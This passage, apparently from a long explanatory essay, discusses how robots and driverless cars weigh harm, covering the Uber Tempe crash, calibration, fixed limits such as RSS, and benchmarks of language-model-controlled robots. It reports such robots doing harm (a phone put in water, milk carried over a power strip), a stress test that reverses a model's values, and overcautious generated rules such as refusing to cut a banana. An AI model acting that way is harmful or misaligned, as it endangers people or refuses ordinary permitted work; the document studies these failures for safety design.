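| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
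| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar first detected her from about 350 feet away, and gentle braking of around 2 metres per second squared from that point would have stopped the car in time. The failure came in the next two steps. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane as traffic normally does. It could predict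 that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The label hardly mattered for estimating harm. Whatever the object was, it was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Software that kept one record of its positions, and a probability for each possible label, could have predicted the crossing without ever deciding what was crossing. (Cruise's software made a similar mistake in 2023, when it acted on one wrong label for a collision.)

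The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the human operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her within Uber's braking limits. In that situation, the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown. It didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

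When a collision is certain, braking has no value under a rule that minimises the probability of a collision, but it has great value under the minimum-expected-harm rule because it reduces the impact speed. On a rough calculation, braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour and the impact energy to about a fifth. The true reduction would have been smaller, because the software also limited how abruptly the braking could increase.

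The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed and braked hard to make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. That result is reassuring about this crash, but it was to be expected because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

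### When the base rate is wrong

Suppose the care robot gets a new fall detector, which raises an alarm in 90 per cent of falls and in 5 per cent of other moments. The probability that an alarm is real depends on both these rates and the base rate, which is how often falls happen.

If 1 per cent of moments are falls, 10,000 moments include 100 falls, of which 90 set off the alarm. The other 9,900 moments produce 495 false alarms. So 90 of the 585 alarms are real, and q is about 15 per cent. This is above the threshold of 9.7 per cent, so the robot catches. If only 0.5 per cent of moments are falls, 10,000 moments produce 45 real alarms and about 498 false ones. Then q is about 8 per cent, below the threshold, and the robot stands still.

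The camera, the person and the alarm can be identical in the two cases. The choice changes when the base rate, which is how often residents start to fall, crosses about 0.59 per cent, or 1 moment in 169. Few care homes know this rate anywhere near that precisely, and it may well change overnight when someone starts a new sleeping pill.

Underestimating the rate does more harm here than overestimating it. If the true rate is 1 per cent and the robot assumes 0.5, it ignores every alarm, which adds 1,035 units of harm over 10,000 moments. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent and the robot assumes 1, it catches at every alarm, which adds about 233. A robot that gives the two rates equal probability should use their average, 0.75 per cent, and catch at every alarm.

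The false-alarm rate can also reverse the choice. If falls occur in 1 per cent of moments, the robot should stop responding to alarms once the detector gives false alarms in more than about 8.5 per cent of harmless moments. A detector tested on people walking and sitting could easily exceed that rate in a home with a dance class.

More data would help. A home could distinguish a fall rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent by having somebody check 10,000 moments, because it would expect 100 falls in the first case and 50 in the second. But once the robot starts catching people, many of the falls it prevents will look just like needless grabs, so the home may have to measure the base rate before it lets the robot use its arms.

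### Calibration, and how it is lost

A robot's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. When it assigns a 15 per cent probability to a fall, a fall should occur about 15 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a robot useful. A robot that ignored its camera and gave every moment a probability of 1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated in a home where falls occurred in 1 per cent of moments, but it would never catch anybody.

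Estimates that are well calibrated on average can also be wrong for particular people. Suppose the robot gives a set of alarms a 15 per cent chance of being real. Half come from residents with a tremor, whose alarms are real 5 per cent of the time, and half from other residents, whose alarms are real 25 per cent of the time. The estimate is right on average, but the robot should be standing still when the alarm comes from a resident with a tremor.

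For a robot with two actions, calibration matters most near the threshold. If the true probability is 60 per cent and the robot estimates 15 per cent, it still catches, because both values are above the threshold. Estimating 11 per cent when the true probability is 8 per cent is a much smaller error, but it changes what the robot does because the threshold lies between the two values.

CATWAY, the gate for robot instructions, shows how much can depend on one such number. In an earlier design that used only the language model's ten votes for "clear", "ambiguous", "infeasible" or "unsafe", Derner converted the votes into probabilities with the formula

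probability of a condition = (votes for it + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

The number ν controls how much probability goes to conditions that got no votes. Suppose all ten votes are for "clear". At ν = 0.1, the other three conditions share about 3 per cent of the probability, and at ν = 1 they share about 21 per cent.

With CATWAY's loss matrix, the robot should execute an instruction with ten "clear" votes only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. At that value, the other three conditions have a combined probability of 10.7 per cent. Votes were unanimous for 74 to 98 per cent of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and its settings. For most instructions, then, calibrating the probabilities affected the decision only by putting ν above or below a single threshold.

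The fitted value for Gemma 4 without a reasoning step was 0.447, so its vote-only gate never executed a clear instruction in any of the tests. This was defensible on household instructions, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. But when Derner moved the gate to a factory arm and a delivery robot, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, and the robots still asked a question every time. The mean loss there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 when the same model chose an action directly. If the fitted value had been one step lower, at 0.398, the loss would have been 0.039.

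Derner could have seen the danger in the calibration data. Across many random resamples of the data, ν exceeded the threshold 51 per cent of the time, so the gate's behaviour was close to a coin toss. The final version of CATWAY avoids the problem because it also uses the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, which differ between instructions even when the votes don't. With these ratings added, Gemma's loss on the new robots fell to 0.028.

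The care robot's detector is just as coarse, since it gives only an alarm or no alarm. Calibrating it means deciding whether an alarm puts q above 9.7 per cent, and a setting that is right in one home can be wrong for every alarm in another. If the detector also measured how far and how fast the person was tilting, the robot could catch the person after some alarms and stand still after others.

The obvious remedy is to refit the probabilities in each new place, which requires new examples with known answers. Corrections learned elsewhere are not a safe substitute. Derner cites earlier research in which a correction fitted in one setting made calibration worse in about a third of the new settings where researchers tried it.

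### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

A robot that picks the option with the lowest estimated harm tends to underestimate that option's harm, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it compares several ways of reaching past someone, each with a true expected harm of 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4. With one option, the estimate averages 3. With two, the lower estimate is 2 unless both are 4, so it averages 2.5. With ten, the lowest estimate is almost certain to be 2, although the true expected harm is still 3.

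Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it makes the rule favour the actions the robot knows least about. The curse does no damage in that example because all the options are equally good. But suppose the robot could also stop and go round, which long experience has shown does 2.5 units of harm. One of the ten uncertain reaches will almost always have an estimate of 2, so the robot will almost always choose a reach and do half a unit more harm than necessary.

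Planners that generate hundreds of paths and choose the one with the lowest estimated risk are especially likely to choose a path because its risk was underestimated. The problem is smaller when the same error affects many paths. If the robot has misjudged how fast a pedestrian is walking, for example, many of the paths may look too safe by a similar amount, and their ranking may not change.

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the normal value for that kind of action, and to move noisier estimates further. If a certain kind of reach nearly always does about 3 units of harm, an estimate of 2 is probably too low, and the robot should treat it as close to 3. A robot that applies Bayes' rule with accurate base rates makes this correction automatically. If the estimates come from random simulations, the robot can also simulate the chosen action again before carrying it out. The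 new estimate isn't biased low, because the robot didn't use it to choose the action.

The same bias affects anyone who uses the robots' own figures to judge whether their risk is acceptable. A manufacturer that added up the harm its robots estimated for every action they took would get too low a total, even with unbiased sensors, so it should count actual injuries instead.

### Harms nobody listed

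The errors discussed so far are in numbers that the designer knew were needed, but a robot can also cause harm that its model leaves out. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by large AI models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In the physical tests, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water as instructed, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. An ordinary collision checker would have passed both movements because the arm hit nothing.

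Without extra safeguards, the models did harm in 9 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the setting. LEASH adds a written safety policy and three checks, which review the task, each action, and operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11 per cent to zero. Four of the five models tested with LEASH on the physical robot also did no harm, but each had only 13 runs. A model that does harm in one run out of five on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 13 runs without harm.

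Zhu and colleagues wrote programs to detect harmful events in the simulated tasks, such as a device entering a liquid or a held object touching a person. They couldn't define every possible hazard in advance, so a human reviewer checked every run and made the final decision, but a robot at work has no such reviewer.

They also had trouble with potential harm, meaning a situation that has damaged nothing yet but probably would if nobody intervened. They gave it the same label as actual harm, because judging how close each run came to an accident would have been subjective and inconsistent. An arm about to hit a person and an arm that strikes the tabletop therefore each count as one harm.

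This is a reasonable way to score a benchmark, but it leaves out the probability and severity of harm, which are both needed to calculate expected harm. A harm rate of 11 per cent could mean frequent near misses with cups or occasional knives in hands. Designers also face a problem if trained reviewers watching a video can't agree on how close a run came to an accident, because those reviewers will struggle to produce the examples from which a robot could learn to estimate it.

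A related weakness is that Zhu and colleagues chose the thresholds for LEASH's checks without deriving them from losses. A model scores the safety of each proposed step from 0 to 1, and LEASH allows the step if the score is above 0.5, or above 0.3 for releasing and pouring. Releasing and pouring are the hardest operations to undo, yet they get the more lenient threshold. The action has already passed an earlier check, which may justify some leniency, but using a loss matrix would have required specifying how much.

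A harm missing from the designer's list changes the robot's choice only if it is more likely under one action than another. At q = 15 per cent, the care robot's expected harm is about 2.8 for catching and 4.6 for standing still. If the designer forgot that a catching arm can tear fragile skin, the robot still chooses correctly unless such tears add more than about 1.8 units to the expected harm of catching. Staff can look for such gaps by recording every injury and near miss that doesn't fit the list. This works for common harms, but a rare, severe harm may not appear in the records until it has happened, which is one reason some designers prefer to plan for the worst case.

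### When to look again

Many of these errors shrink if the robot gets more information before it acts. Suppose that at q = 15 per cent another look would show for certain whether the person is falling, but the delay would make a catch rougher. If L is the harm of a late catch, looking first has an expected harm of q × L, since the robot does nothing if nobody is falling. Catching at once has an expected harm of 3 − q. Looking is better if

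L < (3 − q)/q, which is about 18.5 units

This is a generous limit, given that a prompt catch does 2 units of harm and a fall does 30. The limit shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer that the person is falling:

| Probability of a fall (q) | Best action without looking | Look first if a late catch does less harm than |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Stand still | 30 |
| 15% | Catch | 18.5 |
| 50% | Catch | 5 |
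| 90% | Catch | 2.3 |

If the robot estimates an 8 per cent chance of a fall, it would stand still unless it looked again, so looking is worthwhile as long as a late catch is any better than a fall. At 90 per cent, the robot has almost nothing to learn from looking and should accept hardly any delay.

In practice, a second look can also be wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the person is falling, the limit at 15 per cent drops from 18.5 to about 15.4. This assumes that its errors are independent of the first look's, but a second image from the same camera in the same poor light may repeat the mistake.

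A second check is useless if no result could change the robot's decision. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen both when a mistake would do little harm and when it would do a great deal. Suppose a robot is about to hand a resident a pill, with a 10 per cent chance that it is the wrong one. Refusing does 5 units of harm. Scanning the pill first does none, and the scanner is right 90 per cent of the time. If the wrong pill would do less than 10 units of harm, the robot should hand it over without scanning, because even a scan indicating the wrong pill would leave only a 50 per cent chance that it was wrong. Between 10 and 410 units, the robot should scan. Above 410, it should refuse without scanning, because even a scan indicating the right pill would leave about a 1.2 per cent chance that it was wrong. With a better scanner, the upper limit would be higher.

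In one test environment, Wang and colleagues' program for software agents spent 34 per cent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. It let the agents go ahead in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent under the fixed policy, and neither policy led to any harmful approvals. In another environment, it spent 21 per cent less, but slightly fewer tasks were completed. The tests did not involve robots, and a robot that waits while somebody is falling risks far more harm than a software agent waiting for a database to respond.

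Extra information can make decisions worse. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives the theoretical example of a car behind a truck in the next lane. The truck brakes 10 per cent of the time. A car hidden behind it pulls across 15 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time when the truck brakes. Changing lanes gains 1 unit if the truck is braking and the hidden car stays put, and loses 1 unit in every other case.

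A driver who can't see the truck stays in lane and loses nothing. A driver who sees it brake, but still assumes a 15 per cent chance of a hidden car, expects to gain 0.7 units by changing lanes and instead loses 0.2 on average. Since the truck brakes a tenth of the time, being able to see it has a value of −0.02. Xu proves that this value can't be negative if the driver also uses the observation to predict what is hidden, as Bayes' rule requires.

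The care robot could make this mistake by counting the same evidence twice. In the home where 0.5 per cent of moments are falls, one alarm gives a q of 8 per cent and the robot stands still. If the next frame is almost identical, the alarm will sound again. Software that treats the second alarm as new evidence would raise q to 62 per cent, and a third would raise it to 97 per cent. The robot would then catch the person, although the true probability of a fall has barely changed, and do about 0.4 units more harm on average than if it had relied on the first frame alone.

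Moving the camera is a better way to get fresh evidence, but the robot has to predict which view will help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Active Visual Perception*, a review of robots that choose where to look, that a view with a high predicted value may not provide useful evidence, and that the best viewpoint may be unsafe or out of reach. The optimiser's curse applies here as well, since a robot that picks the most promising of many views will often pick one whose value it has overestimated.

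*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) used a simulation to compare policies for acting on unreliable labels. Fifty animals searched for food among 20 predators, and the labels distinguishing food from predators were sometimes wrong. Under one policy, the animals acted on whichever identity seemed more likely. Under another, they acted only when they were at least 65 per cent sure, and under a third, they used energy to look more closely when they were less sure than that.

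When up to a tenth of the labels were wrong, animals under all three policies survived for about 700 of the 750 steps. When half were wrong, animals that trusted the labels survived for about 200 steps. Those that took a closer look survived longest at every error rate, although more of them starved as the rate increased.

This supports checking before acting, but only in conditions that favour it. The predators never moved, so the only harm in waiting was the energy it used, and the closer look was always more reliable than the first. None of the policies took into account that meeting a predator is far worse than missing a meal. An animal that set its threshold by weighing those two losses might have done nearly as well without the extra looks.

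Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also gave the car time for a second look, but its length did not depend on how likely a collision was. When the delay began, the software already predicted that the bicycle was fully in the car's lane, so waiting would add little information and lose a lot of braking time. Uber later shortened the delay and then removed it, and told the NTSB that its cars did not brake hard for false emergencies more often as a result.

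## When fixed limits do better than calculation

Someone can accept that the best action is the one with the least expected harm and still build a robot that never calculates expected harm. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which determines whether an action was the best one, from a decision procedure, which is how an agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calculating expected value may not be the best procedure even if expected value is the correct criterion. It is often easier to tell which procedure works well over many similar choices than which action is best in one of them. A care home can compare the injuries under two procedures over several months, even if nobody could say whether a particular grab was right.

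In the 1,000 moments, 40 people start to fall and the camera detects 180 lurches, 36 of them in real falls. A robot that follows the fixed rule "catch anyone who lurches" causes 624 units of harm. Suppose a second robot calculates q after each lurch from the person's posture and speed, but its model is so poor that the result is mostly noise. After 60 of the 180 lurches, in effect chosen at random, it calculates a q below 9.7 per cent and stands still. This spares 48 people a needless grab, which saves 144 units, but 12 people fall whom the first robot would have caught, which adds 336 and brings the second robot's total to 816.

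The second robot would do better than the first if fewer than 6 of the 60 people it ignored were really falling. If it chose 60 people to ignore at random, an average of 12 would be falling, so its model must cut that number by more than half to be worth using.

Choosing a fixed rule also requires someone to estimate harm. A designer who works out that a lurch puts q above the action threshold has done the same calculation as the robot. But the designer had months, data from many homes and colleagues to check the answer, while the robot must decide in half a second using one camera.

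A fixed limit can also protect people from faults that the robot's calculation can't detect. Suppose that in one rescue in 10,000, a force sensor in the gripper reads far too low, and the robot squeezes hard enough to do 500 units of harm while calculating that its grip is gentle. A clutch that slips above a set force would prevent this. In one rescue in 1,000, however, the clutch also slips when a heavy person needs a firmer grip, and the resulting fall adds 28 units of harm. On average, the clutch prevents 0.05 units of harm per rescue and causes 0.028, so it is worth fitting. If the sensor failed half as often, the clutch would do slightly more harm than good.

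### Rules that other people can check

Road tests can't easily show that a driverless car is very safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours, and suggested that society would want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. To show that its cars were that safe, a company would need to drive them for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the software. Even then, a car that killed someone once per billion hours on average would have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without a death.

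Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 1 per cent of that distance. They are enough for a good comparison of injury crashes, which are far more common, so the argument applies mainly to the rarest and worst outcomes. For those, a proof that a rule prevents collisions would be more useful than any feasible amount of driving.

Simple rules also help bystanders and investigators. A pedestrian can learn that a car always stops for people on a crossing, but can't learn a threshold that changes with the car's estimate of her frailty. After a crash, an investigator with the car's log can check whether the car kept the required distance. To check whether it minimised expected harm, the investigator would have to reconstruct every probability it used and decide whether each was reasonable.

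### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to make such proofs possible. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response", such as braking. The car can check the condition immediately from present positions and speeds, and it carries out the response when the condition is about to fail. If the condition holds when the response begins, no collision should follow.

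The simplest rule covers one car following another:

safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B (or zero, if this is negative)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front one. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b. B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first three terms give the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term gives the distance the front car covers if it brakes at B. The gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so the proof only has to rule out a collision at those two moments.

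Hasuo gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With these values, the cars need a gap of about 34 metres at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour).

If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the proof fails. A rear car that kept a 34-metre gap and braked only as hard as the rule requires would hit it at about 14 miles per hour. A designer could avoid this by assuming that any car might stop dead, but the required gap would grow to 59 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. A regulator would have to weigh a few more crashes against a lot of delay, so the limit still depends on an estimate of harm.

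No rule can protect a car that is boxed in on a motorway if the cars around it drive into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that forbidding cars to get into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims for cars that never cause a crash, though other drivers may still crash into them. It draws on five principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proofs hold only if all road users meet constraints of this kind, and human drivers often don't.

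The following-distance rule also assumes the car's measurements are correct. It would not have helped the woman in Tempe while Uber's software still classified her as a vehicle in the next lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system fails dangerously in one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and a company can measure the separate rates with a feasible amount of data. This works only if the failures are independent, but heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser at once.

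RSS also doesn't distinguish between a scrape and a death. Its last principle doesn't require a car to scrape a parked van to avoid a child, because the scrape would be another accident. A car that minimised expected harm would scrape the van.

Proving a whole driverless car safe is much harder than proving one rule safe. Hasuo explains that the car's main controller includes machine-learned parts that are hard to verify, and every traffic situation needs its own rule. Hasuo also warned that the existing proofs, written by hand, could contain mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used RSS as a case study in formal verification and testing.

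The practical solution is to let the complicated controller drive while a small program monitors the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the program switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then switches back once the gap is safe. The guarantee covers only situations with a proven rule, and elsewhere safety depends on the main controller. This is probably the most promising kind of fixed limit for robots controlled by large AI models, because nobody has to understand the model to prove that the limit works.

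### Limits above goals

Weld and Etzioni gave their 1994 software agent two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, even if a human orders it to. For example, every file must be either backed up on tape or still on the disk. If someone tells the agent to free up disk space, it can copy a file to tape and then delete it, but it refuses if it can't free up space without breaking the constraint. A "restore" constraint only has to hold again when the agent finishes, and human orders override it. If the agent can only obey an order by leaving a file uncompressed that was compressed before, it obeys. A care robot might have a dont-disturb constraint against blocking fire exits and a restore constraint to put walking frames back where it found them.

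An agent with these constraints always has a permitted option. A dont-disturb constraint forbids the agent to create new violations but doesn't require it to repair old ones, so doing nothing satisfies every constraint and no two can conflict. The weakness of this design is that it also permits a robot to stand still while somebody falls. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by assuming that nothing in the agent's world changes unless the agent changes it.

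*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes ranking certain human rights against interference, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured, above an AI system's goals. The system would estimate the risk that a plan violates one of these rights and block the plan if the risk exceeded a very low threshold. Below the threshold, it would penalise the plan in proportion to the risk, so it would still have a reason to make a permitted plan safer.

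The penalty has to be large. If a task is worth at most R, and the designer wants the penalty alone to rule out any plan with more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of a violation, the penalty must be at least 1,000R. (The formula that Bajgar and Horenovsky print divides R by the probability that the system should respect the right, which gives a penalty barely larger than R.)

They would also block every action when the system has too little information to tell whether any is safe. This makes sense for a program that trades shares, but a care robot whose camera fails while it is holding up a resident should lower her into a chair.

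### Limits checked before a score

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, combine hard limits with a weighted score. A language model rates each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mentioning things that don't exist in the home, and for contradicting the robot's map. The overall risk is

risk = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × missing things + 0.3 × contradiction

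The gate then applies these tests in order:

1. Reject the instruction if the score for missing things is above 0.80 or the score for contradiction is above 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if ambiguity is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, execute if the overall risk is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher.

The robot applies the hard limits before the overall risk score because an average can be low even when one score is very high. In a home without a piano, "Go to the piano" might score 0.9 for missing objects and 0 for everything else. The overall risk is only 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification if it used the average alone, but the hard limit makes it refuse.

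With these settings, the weighted score can never cause a refusal and only determines the choice between executing and asking. An instruction that passes all the limits has a risk of at most 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, just below the refusal threshold of 0.70.

Sobczak and colleagues created TRUST-NAV, the benchmark that Derner later used for CATWAY, and tested the gate on its 206 instructions. They compared it with the same language model used in two other ways. One planner had the same map tools but no gate, and a simpler one had only a list of objects. The percentages of correct decisions to execute, ask or reject were:

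| | Ambiguous | Missing things | Contradictory | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 87.8 | 82.5 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| Same tools, no gate | 58.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Object list only | 78.0 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

The gate did best on ambiguous and contradictory instructions, though its lead on the contradictory ones was only three instructions out of 30. It did worse on ordinary requests. For routes with several stops, the robot produced exactly the right plan 43 per cent of the time with the gate and 66 per cent of the time with the same tools but no gate. The benchmark measures whether robots recognise bad instructions, not whether they avoid injuring people.

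Sobczak and colleagues chose the weights by trial on a small set of examples. CATWAY's thresholds follow from its loss matrix, so an operator can see which judgement to change. Nobody can tell from a limit of 0.80 how bad a wasted trip is considered compared with a needless refusal.

### Planning for the worst

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a robot could compare worst outcomes instead. In an essay written at McGill University, De Luca-Baratta imagines someone on the roof of an abandoned building on a foggy night, deciding whether to throw a brick off it. Nobody can say how likely the brick is to hit a passer-by, but keeping it is certainly safe. De Luca-Baratta recommends choosing whichever action seems least likely to lead to the worst outcome.

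A strict worst-case rule, or maximin, makes the care robot catch every time, because a fall is worse than any grab. Over the 1,000 moments, this would cause 40 × 2 + 960 × 3 = 2,960 units of harm, more than twice the 1,200 from never catching anybody and nearly five times the 624 from catching only after a lurch.

Considering only plausible outcomes helps a great deal. The probability of a fall is 20 per cent after a lurch and about 0.5 per cent otherwise. If the robot ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent, it catches after a lurch and otherwise stands still, and the total falls back to 624. But the designer is then using probabilities again, and the limit on what counts as plausible has become an action threshold.

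De Luca-Baratta's "seems least likely" is also a rough probability. De Luca-Baratta applies it to driverless cars and concludes that, until there is better evidence, they should protect their passengers whatever the harm to others, because buyers might otherwise avoid them and more people would die in ordinary crashes. Whether a car hits a pedestrian would then depend on a guess about sales.

Worst-case thinking leads to doing nothing in the brick example only because doing nothing is safe there. A care robot that has lost its sensors needs a fallback that suits its situation, such as stopping if its arms are empty and gently lowering the person if it is holding someone.

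### Constitutions for robots

Designers can also write limits in ordinary language for an AI model to apply. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules from pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested something dangerous to add to each picture, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another model added it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules against the bad ones, such as a rule never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

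Software merged a long list of rules into a constitution, keeping a rule only if it added something new and caused no ethical conflict. A model then looked for a situation in which each rule would fail, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated this up to ten times.

The team also released the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes scenes made in this way and others based on injury reports from American hospitals. A model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates a constitution, and its score is how often it agrees with human judges. In a second test, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. These were some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

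| Constitution | Normal test | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal test, the 128 generated rules improved agreement by only about four points, and the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The detailed rules helped far more when the model's values were reversed. Sermanet and colleagues explain that a model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of what is good. A model with reversed values will misread a rule about being a good person. The result is good evidence that specific limits can still work when a robot's judgement has failed. However, the amended set of 128 rules contains about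 300,000 characters, far too many for most people to check.

Some of the amendments pair a prohibition with an instruction to minimise harm. The First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment to minimise harm lets it operate. But the amendment gives no severities or probabilities, so the model has to decide each time whether the prohibition or the exception applies. Amending the rules often helped. For one set of 32 generated rules, five rounds raised the average of the two tests from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but for the Three Laws, ten rounds lowered it from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent, perhaps because each exception gave the model more to interpret.

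Generated rules can also be far too strict. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. A care robot that followed this rule couldn't open a door to help someone who had fallen in the next room. The benchmark wouldn't measure that harm, because it scores judgements about instructions rather than the results of a robot's actions.

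### Choosing between a limit and a calculation

A fixed limit is better when the harm would be severe, the robot can't reliably estimate its probability, and obeying the limit has only minor drawbacks. The gripper's clutch meets all three conditions. Calculation is better when every option does some harm, the right choice varies from case to case, and someone has checked the robot's probabilities in the place where it works. Deciding whether to catch someone usually meets these conditions.

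Limits work worst when they rule out every option, as a low ceiling on risk does for the care robot at q = 0.2. A designer should decide in advance what the robot does when no option meets the limit. In that case, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner picks the path with the least risk. RSS still makes a car brake after another driver has cut in so closely that the guarantee no longer holds. A robot is most likely to run out of permitted options in an emergency, so the fallback may matter more than the limit.

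A care home could start with the rule "catch anyone who lurches" and have the robot calculate q in the background without acting on it. Staff could then review recordings of 200 lurches where the robot would have stood still if it had followed the calculation. If the calculation is mostly noise, about 40 of the 200 will have been real falls, and the home should keep the simple rule. If only about 10 were, the rate is 5 per cent, well below the threshold of 9.7 per cent, and the robot should start using its own estimates. The clutch should stay on in either case.
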